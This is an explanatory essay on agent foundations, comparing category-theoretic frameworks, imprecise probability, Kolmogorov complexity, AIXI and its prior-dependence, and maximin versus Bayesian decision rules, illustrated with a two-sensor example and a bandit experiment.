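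Garrabrant also carried the idea of a subagent over to factored sets. A team member C is a subagent of a team D if, once we know what D does, C's choices give no further information about the parts of the world we care about. For example, a member may take part in internal discussions that affect the world only through the team's official decisions. Unlike the definition for frames, this one stays the same if we swap the member with the world, and Garrabrant acknowledged that something might have been lost. He told AXRP that factored sets had left him more confused about how to define an agent.

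### Categories for probability and learning

Other researchers have built categories around probability. In a *Markov category*, morphisms behave like random processes, and we can copy or discard any object. This lets us define a deterministic process without mentioning numbers. A process is deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running the process on each copy. The sensors in our example are not deterministic. Two copies of one reading always agree, but two sensors that read the same bit agree only 98.02% of the time. A proof that uses only such definitions holds in every Markov category. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses a variant of these categories for evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world.

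Credal sets don't form a Markov category in the most obvious way, because the order of unrelated steps can change the result. Suppose someone may have reversed Y's wiring, and we can't assign a probability to this. If they decide before the hidden bit is set, Y reads 0 half the time whatever they do, so always guessing 0 guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If they decide afterwards, their choice might depend on the hidden bit, so Y could read 1 with probability 0.99 whatever the bit is, which reduces the guarantee to 0.01. The standard method for combining convex sets gives these different answers even if neither step refers to the other, which can't happen in a Markov category.

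Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) show in *Compositional imprecise probability* that the problem is more general. They consider simple programs that can flip fair coins and make choices of unknown probability. They want to be able to reorder unrelated steps, remove unused steps, and move a step that occurs in both branches of an if-then-else in front of it. These rules imply that a program with one unknown choice, shared by both branches, equals a program with a separate unknown choice in each branch. The two programs should have different credal sets, but no model that obeys all the rules can distinguish them.

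Their solution is to name the unknown choices. A program becomes a function that takes a value for each named choice and returns an ordinary probability distribution. In our example, if a single name covers the wiring, there are two possible values, and Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either. If the wiring has one name when the hidden bit is 0 and another when it is 1, there are four combinations of values, and in one of them Y is 1 with probability 0.99. The guarantees are still 0.5 and 0.01, but the difference now comes from the names instead of the order of the steps.

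Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs in this way never gives a larger credal set than the standard method, so its guarantees are at least as good. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would either break the rules for combining them or equate different credal sets. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the idea into a small programming language within Haskell, whose type checker enforces the approach. The language can calculate exact results or bounds from the same compiled program.

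*Categorical cybernetics* describes systems that agents steer. Its main objects are *parametrised optics*, processes in which information flows forwards and backwards, as when an agent acts and then uses the outcome to revise its estimates. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) notes that the framework still lacked a feedback mechanism, which is central to cybernetics. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, show that many of the main kinds of reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, are special cases of one construction. They take this as strong evidence that the approach is natural. However, describing known algorithms in a new way doesn't by itself tell us how quickly they learn or how much regret they have.

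### One language for safety proofs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on a common language through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its grants have supported the Oxford project and some of the researchers behind *Order in Partial Markov Categories* (2025). ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) explains the reasoning of the programme's director, David "davidad" Dalrymple. Human experts and AI assistants would use the language to write models of real systems, safety requirements, and proofs that a neural network controlling the system meets those requirements. Existing modelling languages can't express such proofs. The report compares the potential benefit to that of relational algebra, which became the basis of modern database theory in 1970.

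At a meeting in March 2024, participants moved towards agreement on how to organize systems and requirements into categories, and identified research problems that seemed tractable. One problem was how to combine named unknown choices with measures whose total need not be 1, which are useful for updating on evidence. The a-measures of infra-Bayesianism also need not total 1, so a solution might bring the two theories closer together. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theory teams are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

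This goal differs from that of agent foundations. To verify a controller, engineers need a model of one system and a proof about one controller, not a definition of agency or a theorem about agents in general.

### What a shared notation buys

So far, the other alignment research programs seem to have gained few usable theorems from category theory. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a wiki for category theorists, contains a short definition and no theorem. Liell-Cock and Staton mention infra-Bayesianism as an application of imprecise probability, but their results are about how programs combine, not how agents learn. Category theory does not appear to be the original source of any regret bound for infra-Bayesian agents or any translation guarantee for natural latents.

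A notation can still be valuable if it prevents mistakes. If one team models the hidden bit and another models the wiring, then before combining their models they must decide whether the wiring can depend on the bit. Otherwise they might claim a guarantee of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.01. With a notation that names such choices, they have to state this decision, and software can check that they have followed the rules. This benefit doesn't require a new theorem about either model, but only teams that want to combine their work gain from it.

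The claim that category theory lets us compare formalisms without choosing one is harder to defend, because we still have to choose the morphisms. If we compare agents using frames, a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 20% of the time give the same table, so we lose the probabilities that make copying X worthwhile. If we use tables of probabilities instead, the sensor and the observer's inference about the hidden bit are both morphisms, and the tables don't show which one describes a cause. Each choice leaves out something that researchers in at least one program consider essential.

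Natural latents would be a good test, because they still lack a definition of mediation for agents with credal sets. Markov categories suggest a definition in which a latent mediates between X and Y if we can produce X and Y by copying the latent and running a separate process on each copy. To use this definition with named choices, we would have to decide whether the two processes may share an unknown choice. We would also need a way to measure approximate mediation, because the translation guarantee depends on errors measured in bits, and the definition only tells us whether mediation is exact.

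## The case for program length as shared background

The formalisms described so far require the researcher to choose the hypotheses, variables or worlds. Algorithmic information theory uses computer programs as the hypotheses for every problem and gives shorter programs more weight.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

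The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine U can run programs written for another machine V if they come with a translator. The translator has a fixed length c, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x. This is the *invariance theorem*, and it lets mathematicians talk about "the" complexity of a string as long as an additive constant doesn't matter.

### From entropy to program length

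Suppose the two sensors run for n rounds, and let x and y be the strings of their readings. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x as input. One program that does this copies x and flips the readings in a stored list of rounds where the sensors disagree. In 1,000 rounds there are about 20 disagreements. Specifying which 20 rounds takes 138 bits, specifying how many there are takes about 10, and the rest of the program takes a constant number. In a million rounds, the list takes about 140,300 bits. The program's length per round approaches 0.14 bits, which is the entropy left in Y once X is known, and for nearly all strings of readings no program is much shorter.

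The two quantities differ when the data contain a pattern that the probabilities don't capture. If the sensors disagreed in exactly every fiftieth round, an observer who treated the rounds as independent would calculate about 0.14 bits per round. But a short program could flip every fiftieth reading, so K(y | x) would hardly grow with n. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for individual strings and doesn't require a probability distribution.

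### Predicting and acting with short programs

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff used program length to make predictions. His *universal prior* gives a program of p bits the weight 2^(−p), so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. The probability of a string is the total weight of all programs whose output starts with it. If a program deterministically generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. An agent that considered only fixed biases failed on Gelb's coin, whose runs double in length. A Solomonoff predictor would make only a limited number of mistakes on it, because a short program prints the whole sequence.

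Hutter's AIXI adds actions. Each hypothesis ν is an environment that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. AIXI combines all of these environments in a mixture ξ:

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(observations and rewards | actions)

It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward in ξ, usually with later rewards discounted.

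The earlier agent had only two hypotheses about Y's wiring and went on copying X for about a hundred rounds after a technician reversed the wiring. AIXI also considers the hypothesis "normal for a hundred rounds, then reversed". If the program for this hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the one for "always normal", it starts with about a millionth of the weight of "always normal". Each disagreement between the sensors after the reversal multiplies its relative weight by 49.5, so four in a row put it ahead.

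Most researchers in agent foundations know at least the outline of this theory. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* teaches it through a dialogue between a computer scientist and an enthusiast. The theory is attractive as common ground because it defines learning, planning and a preference for simplicity in a few lines, without assuming anything about what the world is made of. It also provides the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence.

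### How two compressors can share a category

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell use program length to explain communication. A customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings the right thing. Both are Solomonoff inductors, so each has compressed everything they have seen. Wentworth and Lorell ask why one example is enough, even though the bartender might sort drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour.

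Wentworth and Lorell answer with a version of natural latents in which short programs replace probabilities. Each observed drink is a string of data. A string Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: Λ, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the drinks.
- *Redundancy*: for each drink taken alone, Λ together with some string of details is close to the shortest description of that drink.

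If the customer and the bartender have each found a natural latent for the same drinks, a short program can compute either latent from the other. When the bartender makes a new drink by combining the latent with new random details, the drink also fits the customer's category.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for entropies, with extra error terms that grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved. It assumes that both inductors use the same machine and already divide the world into the same individual drinks. A footnote allows for different machines by adding the length of the translator to the error.

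A reviewer found the result encouraging because it suggests that natural latents are not an artefact of one kind of probability model. But the reviewer noted that the post never proves such latents exist, and suggested constructing one by running a complex program on several long random strings. The two sensors do not provide an example, because describing n hidden bits and then X's errors takes about 1.081n bits, while describing X's readings directly takes about n. The excess grows in proportion to n, so the hidden bits fail the redundancy condition by a growing margin.

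### Missing probability as ignorance

Some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing another. If such programs hold a tenth of the weight, the probabilities of the next symbol add up to only 0.9. Nobody can remove these programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify all of them. The universal prior is therefore only a *semimeasure*, a function ν on strings that satisfies

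ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa)

where the sum is over every possible next symbol a. The difference between the two sides is the *semimeasure loss* at x.

Researchers often interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting it as total ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure ν then represents a credal set, called its *core*, which contains every probability distribution p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Each distribution in the core divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

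Suppose X has read 0. Programs that together have 90% of the weight predict that Y will read 0 with probability 0.9802, and the rest make no prediction. The semimeasure therefore gives 0.882 to "Y reads 0" and 0.018 to "Y reads 1", leaving 0.1 unassigned. In the core, the probability that Y reads 0 ranges from 0.882 to 0.982, so guessing 0 has a lower expectation of 0.882.

A tool from imprecise probability gives the same figure directly from the semimeasure. The *Choquet integral* of a non-negative reward f adds up, over all thresholds b, the value that ν gives to the event that the reward is at least b:

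∫ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

In the example, the reward reaches any threshold between 0 and 1 exactly when Y reads 0, so the integral is 0.882. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, who gave axioms for the maximin rule, had already shown that the Choquet integral for semimeasures of this kind equals the lowest expected value over the core.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral also equals AIXI's standard value function if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative values. In the worst continuation, the agent then earns 0 forever, which is worth the same as dying. Under these conditions, AIXI is a maximin agent with a credal set, although its designers did not define it that way.

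For other rewards, the two interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses in each round between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2. The first round counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Each time the agent chooses 2, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the agent receives the reward.

| Policy | Value if the loss means death | Value if the loss means ignorance |
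|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that expects zero reward from death chooses 1. An ignorant agent assumes the worst possible continuation, but the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even that continuation is not very bad, and the agent chooses 2. When all rewards are negative, the death interpretation makes dying, which is worth 0, better than living, and earlier work found that such agents become suicidal. The ignorance interpretation removes this incentive, because the worst continuation is never better than carrying on.

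The ignorance interpretation also makes the value easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this doesn't directly improve the best known approximations of AIXI, and they call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep". They also acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One could instead ignore the silent programs and rescale the remaining probabilities, which would make guessing 0 worth 0.9802 in the sensor example.

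The two toolkits overlap less than the theorem might suggest. Kosoy's basic example was an agent that knows every even-numbered bit is 0 and knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A semimeasure can't represent this belief. To express total ignorance about the first bit, it has to lose all its probability there, and its core then contains every distribution, including those in which the even-numbered bits are 1. Missing probability can represent ignorance about everything after a certain point, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave one bit open and still make predictions about the next.

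### An infra-Bayesian AIXI

Kosoy has sketched a theory that would weight each infra-Bayesian hypothesis according to its length. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops the idea by treating a hypothesis as a list of sentences in a formal language where "and" takes the intersection of two sets of distributions and "or" takes the smallest convex set containing both. An infra-Bayesian AIXI would give more weight to shorter lists. If a list fits several models of the environment, the agent could merge them into one credal set.

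This work is unfinished. The logic requires operations such as intersection to be continuous, but on infinite spaces a small change in two sets can cause a jump in their intersection. The researchers tried several kinds of space and found none that worked for the full, higher-order language. A simpler first-order version works on finite sets and covers all of their examples.

They also mention an alternative that stays closer to AIXI. A program may consult an *oracle*, an outside source whose answers could be anything. The program defines one environment for each possible oracle, and the hypothesis is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these environments. The hypothesis's complexity is the length of the program. This handles Kosoy's example, since a short program can print 0 in the even positions and copy the oracle's answers in the odd ones.

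The oracle queries serve the same purpose as Liell-Cock and Staton's named choices. If a program queries the oracle about whether Y's wiring is reversed, the answer can depend on the hidden bit only if the query includes that bit.

### What the constant hides

Program length is a shared language only for statements in which the constant is negligible. A translator between two machines might be thousands of bits long. That makes little difference to a 140,300-bit description of a million rounds of the sensors, but it could be much larger than the 148 bits in question for a thousand rounds. Program length is not useful for a single round, because every one-bit string has a short program. By contrast, an entropy of 0.14 bits means the same thing for one round as for a million.

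*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) discusses two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior, that it depends on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. The usual answer to the first is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, but this applies to the exact priors, which no real predictor can use. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, because anyone testing programs in order of length would have to wait for some that never stop.

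*From AGI to ASI* treats uncomputability as the main difficulty with AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure. It points to algorithms that are still impractical as evidence that an agent's score can, in principle, improve with more computation and data. This may be enough for measuring agents, but it does not meet Kosoy's requirement that an agent be able to calculate with its own hypotheses.

### How the choice of machine can control AIXI

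For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. For any computable policy, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it.

Suppose the policy in the two-sensor example is to guess 0 in every round, over many rounds. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent guesses 0, but gives no reward ever again after its first guess of 1. While the agent keeps guessing 0, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no observation counts against it. With a suitable setting, the agent gives it a probability of 10/11. Ever guessing 1 then has an expected average reward of at most 1/11 per round, compared with about 0.5 for always guessing 0. The agent sees Y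 after every guess and learns that the sensors nearly always agree, but it never copies X.

The new machine needs only about four extra bits to run programs written for the original. This difference would barely affect a predictor, but it permanently lowers AIXI's reward by 0.48 per round.

Leike and Hutter draw several consequences:

- With a bad enough prior, AIXI scores close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter measure based on another machine.
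- For some machine, the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.
- Every policy is *Pareto optimal* over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore no distinction.

Nobody has found a working definition of a "natural" machine, though using one would be an obvious remedy. One attempt was to find a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a short translator to some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

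One reply is that a prior always encodes some knowledge, and an agent that believes disobedience is fatal is right not to test that belief. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never learns about the better options it avoids.

Another reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and sometimes acts at random. With suitable settings, its expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. No deterministic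 agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for margins below 1/4.

The guarantee compares AIQI with the best policy from its current situation. If a random action has already led AIQI into a trap where every reward is 0, AIQI still counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter made the same objection to an earlier exploring agent, which also had to take actions that it knew were probably very harmful or dangerous. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because the agent must either trust its prior about which actions are fatal or find out by trying them.

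### An agent outside its world

AIXI assumes that it is separate from its environment and can affect it only through its actions. It considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains AIXI. Realizability therefore fails in such environments, for much the same reason that led Kosoy to credal sets.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, test the most direct repair. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior to predict its own actions along with its observations, as if the same program might generate both. When the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself.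 If they rescale the prior so that no probability is missing, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether it also learns environments with random noise, such as the two sensors.

They regard *reflective oracles* as a better repair. These oracles answer questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and they sometimes answer at random to avoid paradoxes. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to the same class as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Kim and Lee use the same device to satisfy their assumption that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of the rewards that follow from its behaviour.

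A program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle with estimates that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

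## Worst-case guarantees or averages over a prior

AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, while an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst within each one. This difference can make two agents with the same evidence act differently, whereas most differences between the formalisms affect only how researchers describe a situation.

Let r(a, e) be the expected reward of policy a in the two-sensor example when Y's error rate is e. A Bayesian agent has a prior π over error rates and chooses the policy with the highest average:

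maximize over a: E_π[r(a, e)]

A maximin agent has only a set S of possible error rates, and chooses the policy with the highest guarantee:

maximize over a: min over e in S of r(a, e)

If Y's error rate e could be anything from 0 to 1, the maximin agent ignores X, because copying it guarantees only 0.01 while a fixed guess guarantees 0.5. A Bayesian agent whose prior has a mean error rate of 20% values copying at 0.794, so it copies X. Only the prior's mean matters for a single guess, because the expected reward is linear in e.

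### Reward and regret

Maximin reward is easy to confuse with *minimax regret*, which compares each policy with the best one for the true error rate:

minimize over a: max over e in S of [max over b of r(b, e) − r(a, e)]

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the agent knows that Y's error rate is at most 60%:

| Policy | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret | Average reward if all rates are equally likely |
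|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 0.402 | 0.196 | 0.696 |
| Always guess 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Guess the opposite of X | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.304 |

The maximin agent guesses 0. An agent that minimizes its largest regret copies X, as the Bayesian does, because always guessing 0 would miss out on 0.49 if Y were perfect. If it can randomize, it can reduce its largest regret to 0.163 by copying X with probability 2/3 and otherwise guessing 0. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds instead compare the agent with the best reward it could have guaranteed under the true hypothesis, so an agent can satisfy them and still miss gains that were not guaranteed.

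Economists also use a compromise called the Hurwicz rule, which gives weight t to a policy's lowest expected reward and 1 − t to its highest. With error rates up to 60%, an agent that uses this rule copies X unless t is above about 0.83. The rule is not very different from maximin, because maximin over a smaller range of error rates leads to the same choice. When t is 0.8, copying scores 0.52 under the rule, which is the expected reward copying would guarantee if error rates were at most 48%.

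### The least favourable prior

If e can again take any value and the Bayesian's prior has a mean of 50%, every policy earns 0.5 on average, which is also the most that the maximin agent can guarantee. For a prior with mean m, the best policy earns an average of 0.5 + 0.98·|m − 0.5|, which is lowest when m is 50%. Statisticians call the prior that minimises the best attainable average the *least favourable prior*.

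The *minimax theorem* explains why the two numbers match. A *mixed policy* σ chooses among the ordinary policies at random. If there are finitely many policies and error rates, then

max over σ of min over e of r(σ, e) = min over π of max over a of E_π[r(a, e)]

The left side can't be larger than the right, because a policy's guarantee is never more than its average under any prior. By the theorem, the two sides are in fact equal. In the example, an agent can guarantee at least 0.5 by always guessing 0. It can't guarantee more, because no policy averages more than 0.5 under the prior with a mean of 50%.

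A maximin policy is therefore always among the best policies for a least favourable prior, so a Bayesian with that prior could choose it. However, other policies may be equally good under the same prior. For example, copying X is equally good under a mean of 50%, but it guarantees only 0.01.

The least favourable prior also changes with the decision. Suppose Y's error rate is at most 20%, and the agent must value two tickets, one that pays 1 if the sensors agree and one that pays 1 if they disagree. The maximin agent values the first at 0.794, as if the error rate were 20%, and the second at 0.01, as if it were zero. As with the bets on the Ellsberg urn, no single prior gives both values. A Bayesian uses the same prior for both tickets. The two criteria differ less if the agent chooses a policy for its whole life at the outset, because one least favourable prior then applies to all its decisions.

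### Why average?

A policy is *admissible* if no other policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for every policy there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every world. Results of this kind are called complete class theorems.

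Abram Demski explains the finite case in *Complete Class*. Suppose there are two possible worlds and three actions, whose rewards in the two worlds are (2, 2), (10, 1) and (1, 10). No single action beats (2, 2) in both worlds, but a coin flip between the other two earns 5.5 on average in each. The first action is also not optimal under any prior, because one of the other two always has an expected reward of at least 5.5.

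The general proof plots each policy's rewards as a point, with one coordinate per world. Mixed policies fill in the space between the points, so the attainable points form a convex set. If a policy is admissible, no attainable point improves on it, and a flat surface separates the attainable points from the points that would. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives one weight per world. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior for which the policy is optimal.

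Infinite problems need more general priors. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) proves that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior when losses are bounded below. These priors need only be finitely additive, so the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs may differ from the sum of their probabilities. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) proves a similar result for priors that can include infinitesimal probabilities.

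These theorems are weaker evidence against maximin than they appear. In Demski's example, a maximin agent that can randomize would also choose the coin flip, which is optimal when the worlds are equally likely. The theorems don't determine which prior to use, and they allow a least favourable one.

Maximin has a weakness when a decision repeats. Suppose Y's error rate is unknown but fixed, and the agent sees Y after each guess. Always guessing 0 guarantees an average of 0.5 per round. The agent could instead copy X when the sensors have mostly agreed, reverse X when they have mostly disagreed, and guess 0 when the counts are tied. This policy also guarantees 0.5, and its average is higher for every error rate except exactly 50%, but maximin ranks the two policies equally.

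Coherence arguments identify sets of choices that together defeat their own purpose. Suppose someone believes only that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $1.10 on heads and a ticket that pays $1.10 on tails each have a worst-case expected value of 44 cents. A person who applies maximin to each ticket separately refuses to pay 50 cents for either, and so misses the certain 10-cent profit from buying both. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues from a sequence of bets that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. One reply is that an agent that plans ahead would buy both tickets if it expected both offers, and loses the profit only if it turns down the first ticket without knowing that the second is coming.

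*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) presents a newer theorem in the same tradition. The theorem requires that any action can, in principle, lead to any outcome, so it doesn't apply if the description of an outcome includes the action the agent took.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maximin doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his "Game of Drawers", a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

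| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | Win $10 |

If the player accepts the stated odds inside each box but has no probabilities for the boxes themselves, then under maximin the player should open drawer A, because its lowest average payoff is $3 and drawer B's is $2. The player then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. A Bayesian who gives Box 2 a probability above one in six would open drawer B.

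Soares thinks that caution belongs in the utilities. Someone who prefers a certain $100 to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff and a one in a thousand chance of losing $898 can still be maximizing expected utility, provided that the loss hurts more than the extra dollars help. An infra-Bayesian can accept this point and give money the same utilities, because maximin is only meant for cases where probabilities are missing.

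A more serious objection is that maximin agents refuse bets that anyone should take. Suppose one of two tennis players almost always beats the other, but you don't know which is better. A bookmaker offers you two-to-one odds on the player of your choice. Whichever player you name, the worst case is that you picked the weaker one, so maximin seems to require you to decline. But if you chose the player by flipping a coin, you would win half the time and make money on average, whichever player is better. The objection applies only if you can't randomize or if the bookmaker might foresee the coin flip. Similarly, in Gelb's betting example, answering at random would make the bet worth 5 cents again unless the predictor could foresee the random answer.

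Soares also objects that a maximin agent must divide its uncertainty into two types and keep playing defensively against one of them, however favorable the world turns out to be. A Bayesian can become just as defensive when there is evidence of an adversary, and can take profitable bets otherwise.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid part of this problem because they also have a prior over hypotheses. For example, an agent could learn a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, so it needn't plan its life around that possibility. Similarly, an agent with low regret on a hypothesis that limits Y's error rate to 20% can't go on guessing 0 if that hypothesis is true. But someone still has to choose the prior over hypotheses, so this reply also gives up some of maximin's independence from priors.

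### What a guarantee protects against

The main argument for guarantees is that priors can be wrong. If Y's true error rate is 90%, the Bayesian who expected 0.794 from copying X gets only 0.108. Over repeated rounds with a stable error rate, it would soon notice its mistake, provided its prior allowed for such high rates. It can't learn this way if it makes only one decision, or if an adversary can change the error rate after each round.

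*Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) discusses a related criticism, that Bayesian choice ignores the weight of evidence. An agent that has tested Y thousands of times and found an error rate of 20% values copying at 0.794, and so does an agent that estimates the rate at 20% with hardly any evidence. A Bayesian can answer that the second agent would learn more from another test and might give something up to run one. But this doesn't help if the agent has to guess now.

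Guarantees that cover only exact hypotheses can also permit strange behaviour. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent whose hypotheses are finite state machines, simple programs with fixed memory. The agent has to predict a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if n is square-free (not divisible by any square number above 1) and 0 otherwise. No finite state machine produces this sequence for long. We could therefore modify any reasonable policy to guess every bit wrongly as long as the data match the sequence, and it would still do almost as well on every hypothesis in the class. A guarantee over the class doesn't rule out this modified policy. Yet every fourth bit is 0, because 4 divides every fourth number, and an agent ought to notice this after millions of bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify this pattern and leave the other bits open, as in Kosoy's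 example of the even-numbered bits. An agent with low regret on that hypothesis has to predict nearly all of these 0s correctly.

The complete class theorems don't solve this problem for Bayesians, because they show only that a suitable prior exists over a given list of worlds, not that the list includes the real one or that an agent could compute with the prior.

Credal sets can also leave out the truth. If the agent is certain that Y's error rate is at most 20% and it is really 30%, copying X earns 0.696, which is less than the supposedly guaranteed 0.794. A larger set is more likely to include the truth but gives a weaker guarantee. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses might also need an impractical amount of detail to guarantee anything useful about the real world, and nobody has shown how much detail is enough.

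### The experiment of May 2026

Aryal and colleagues compared the two criteria in simulations. They first checked that their infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single a-measure. In four bandit problems with matched random seeds, the two agents' results were identical.

In the next test, an unknown process sets the chance of a reward anew each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent is certain of one pair of extreme values for the two arms, and some of these priors favour arm 1. The paper acknowledges that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the test shows that Bayesian choices depend on the prior, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

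The agent also finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem at every predictor accuracy tested. One box always contains $1, and a second contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the second box. Taking only the second box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tests planning when the agent's choice affects the prediction, and doesn't involve learning or an unknown prior.

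The most informative test uses safe and risky worlds. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the better arm is a trap in risky worlds. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the trap's loss on each pull. The baselines are a greedy Bayesian, which always takes the action that looks best, and a Bayesian that uses Thompson sampling.

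| Share of risky worlds | Agent (with its prior for risky worlds) | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian (99%) | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (99%) | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian (1%) | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
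| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A median regret of 9.6 is the expected loss from pulling the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to pull that arm until the first catastrophe, lose 1,000, and then stop, since an arm with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull would cause at least one in 63% of 100-round runs if pulled every round.

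Aryal and colleagues report only extreme priors for this test, with none between 1% and 99%. In a risky world, the trap reduces reward by an average of 10 per pull, so an agent that knows which arm is better should avoid the trap if it gives risky worlds a probability above 4% (0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3). A Bayesian that thought safe and risky worlds equally likely would have avoided the trap too. In mostly safe worlds, it would also have lost about as much reward through caution as the infra-Bayesian agent.

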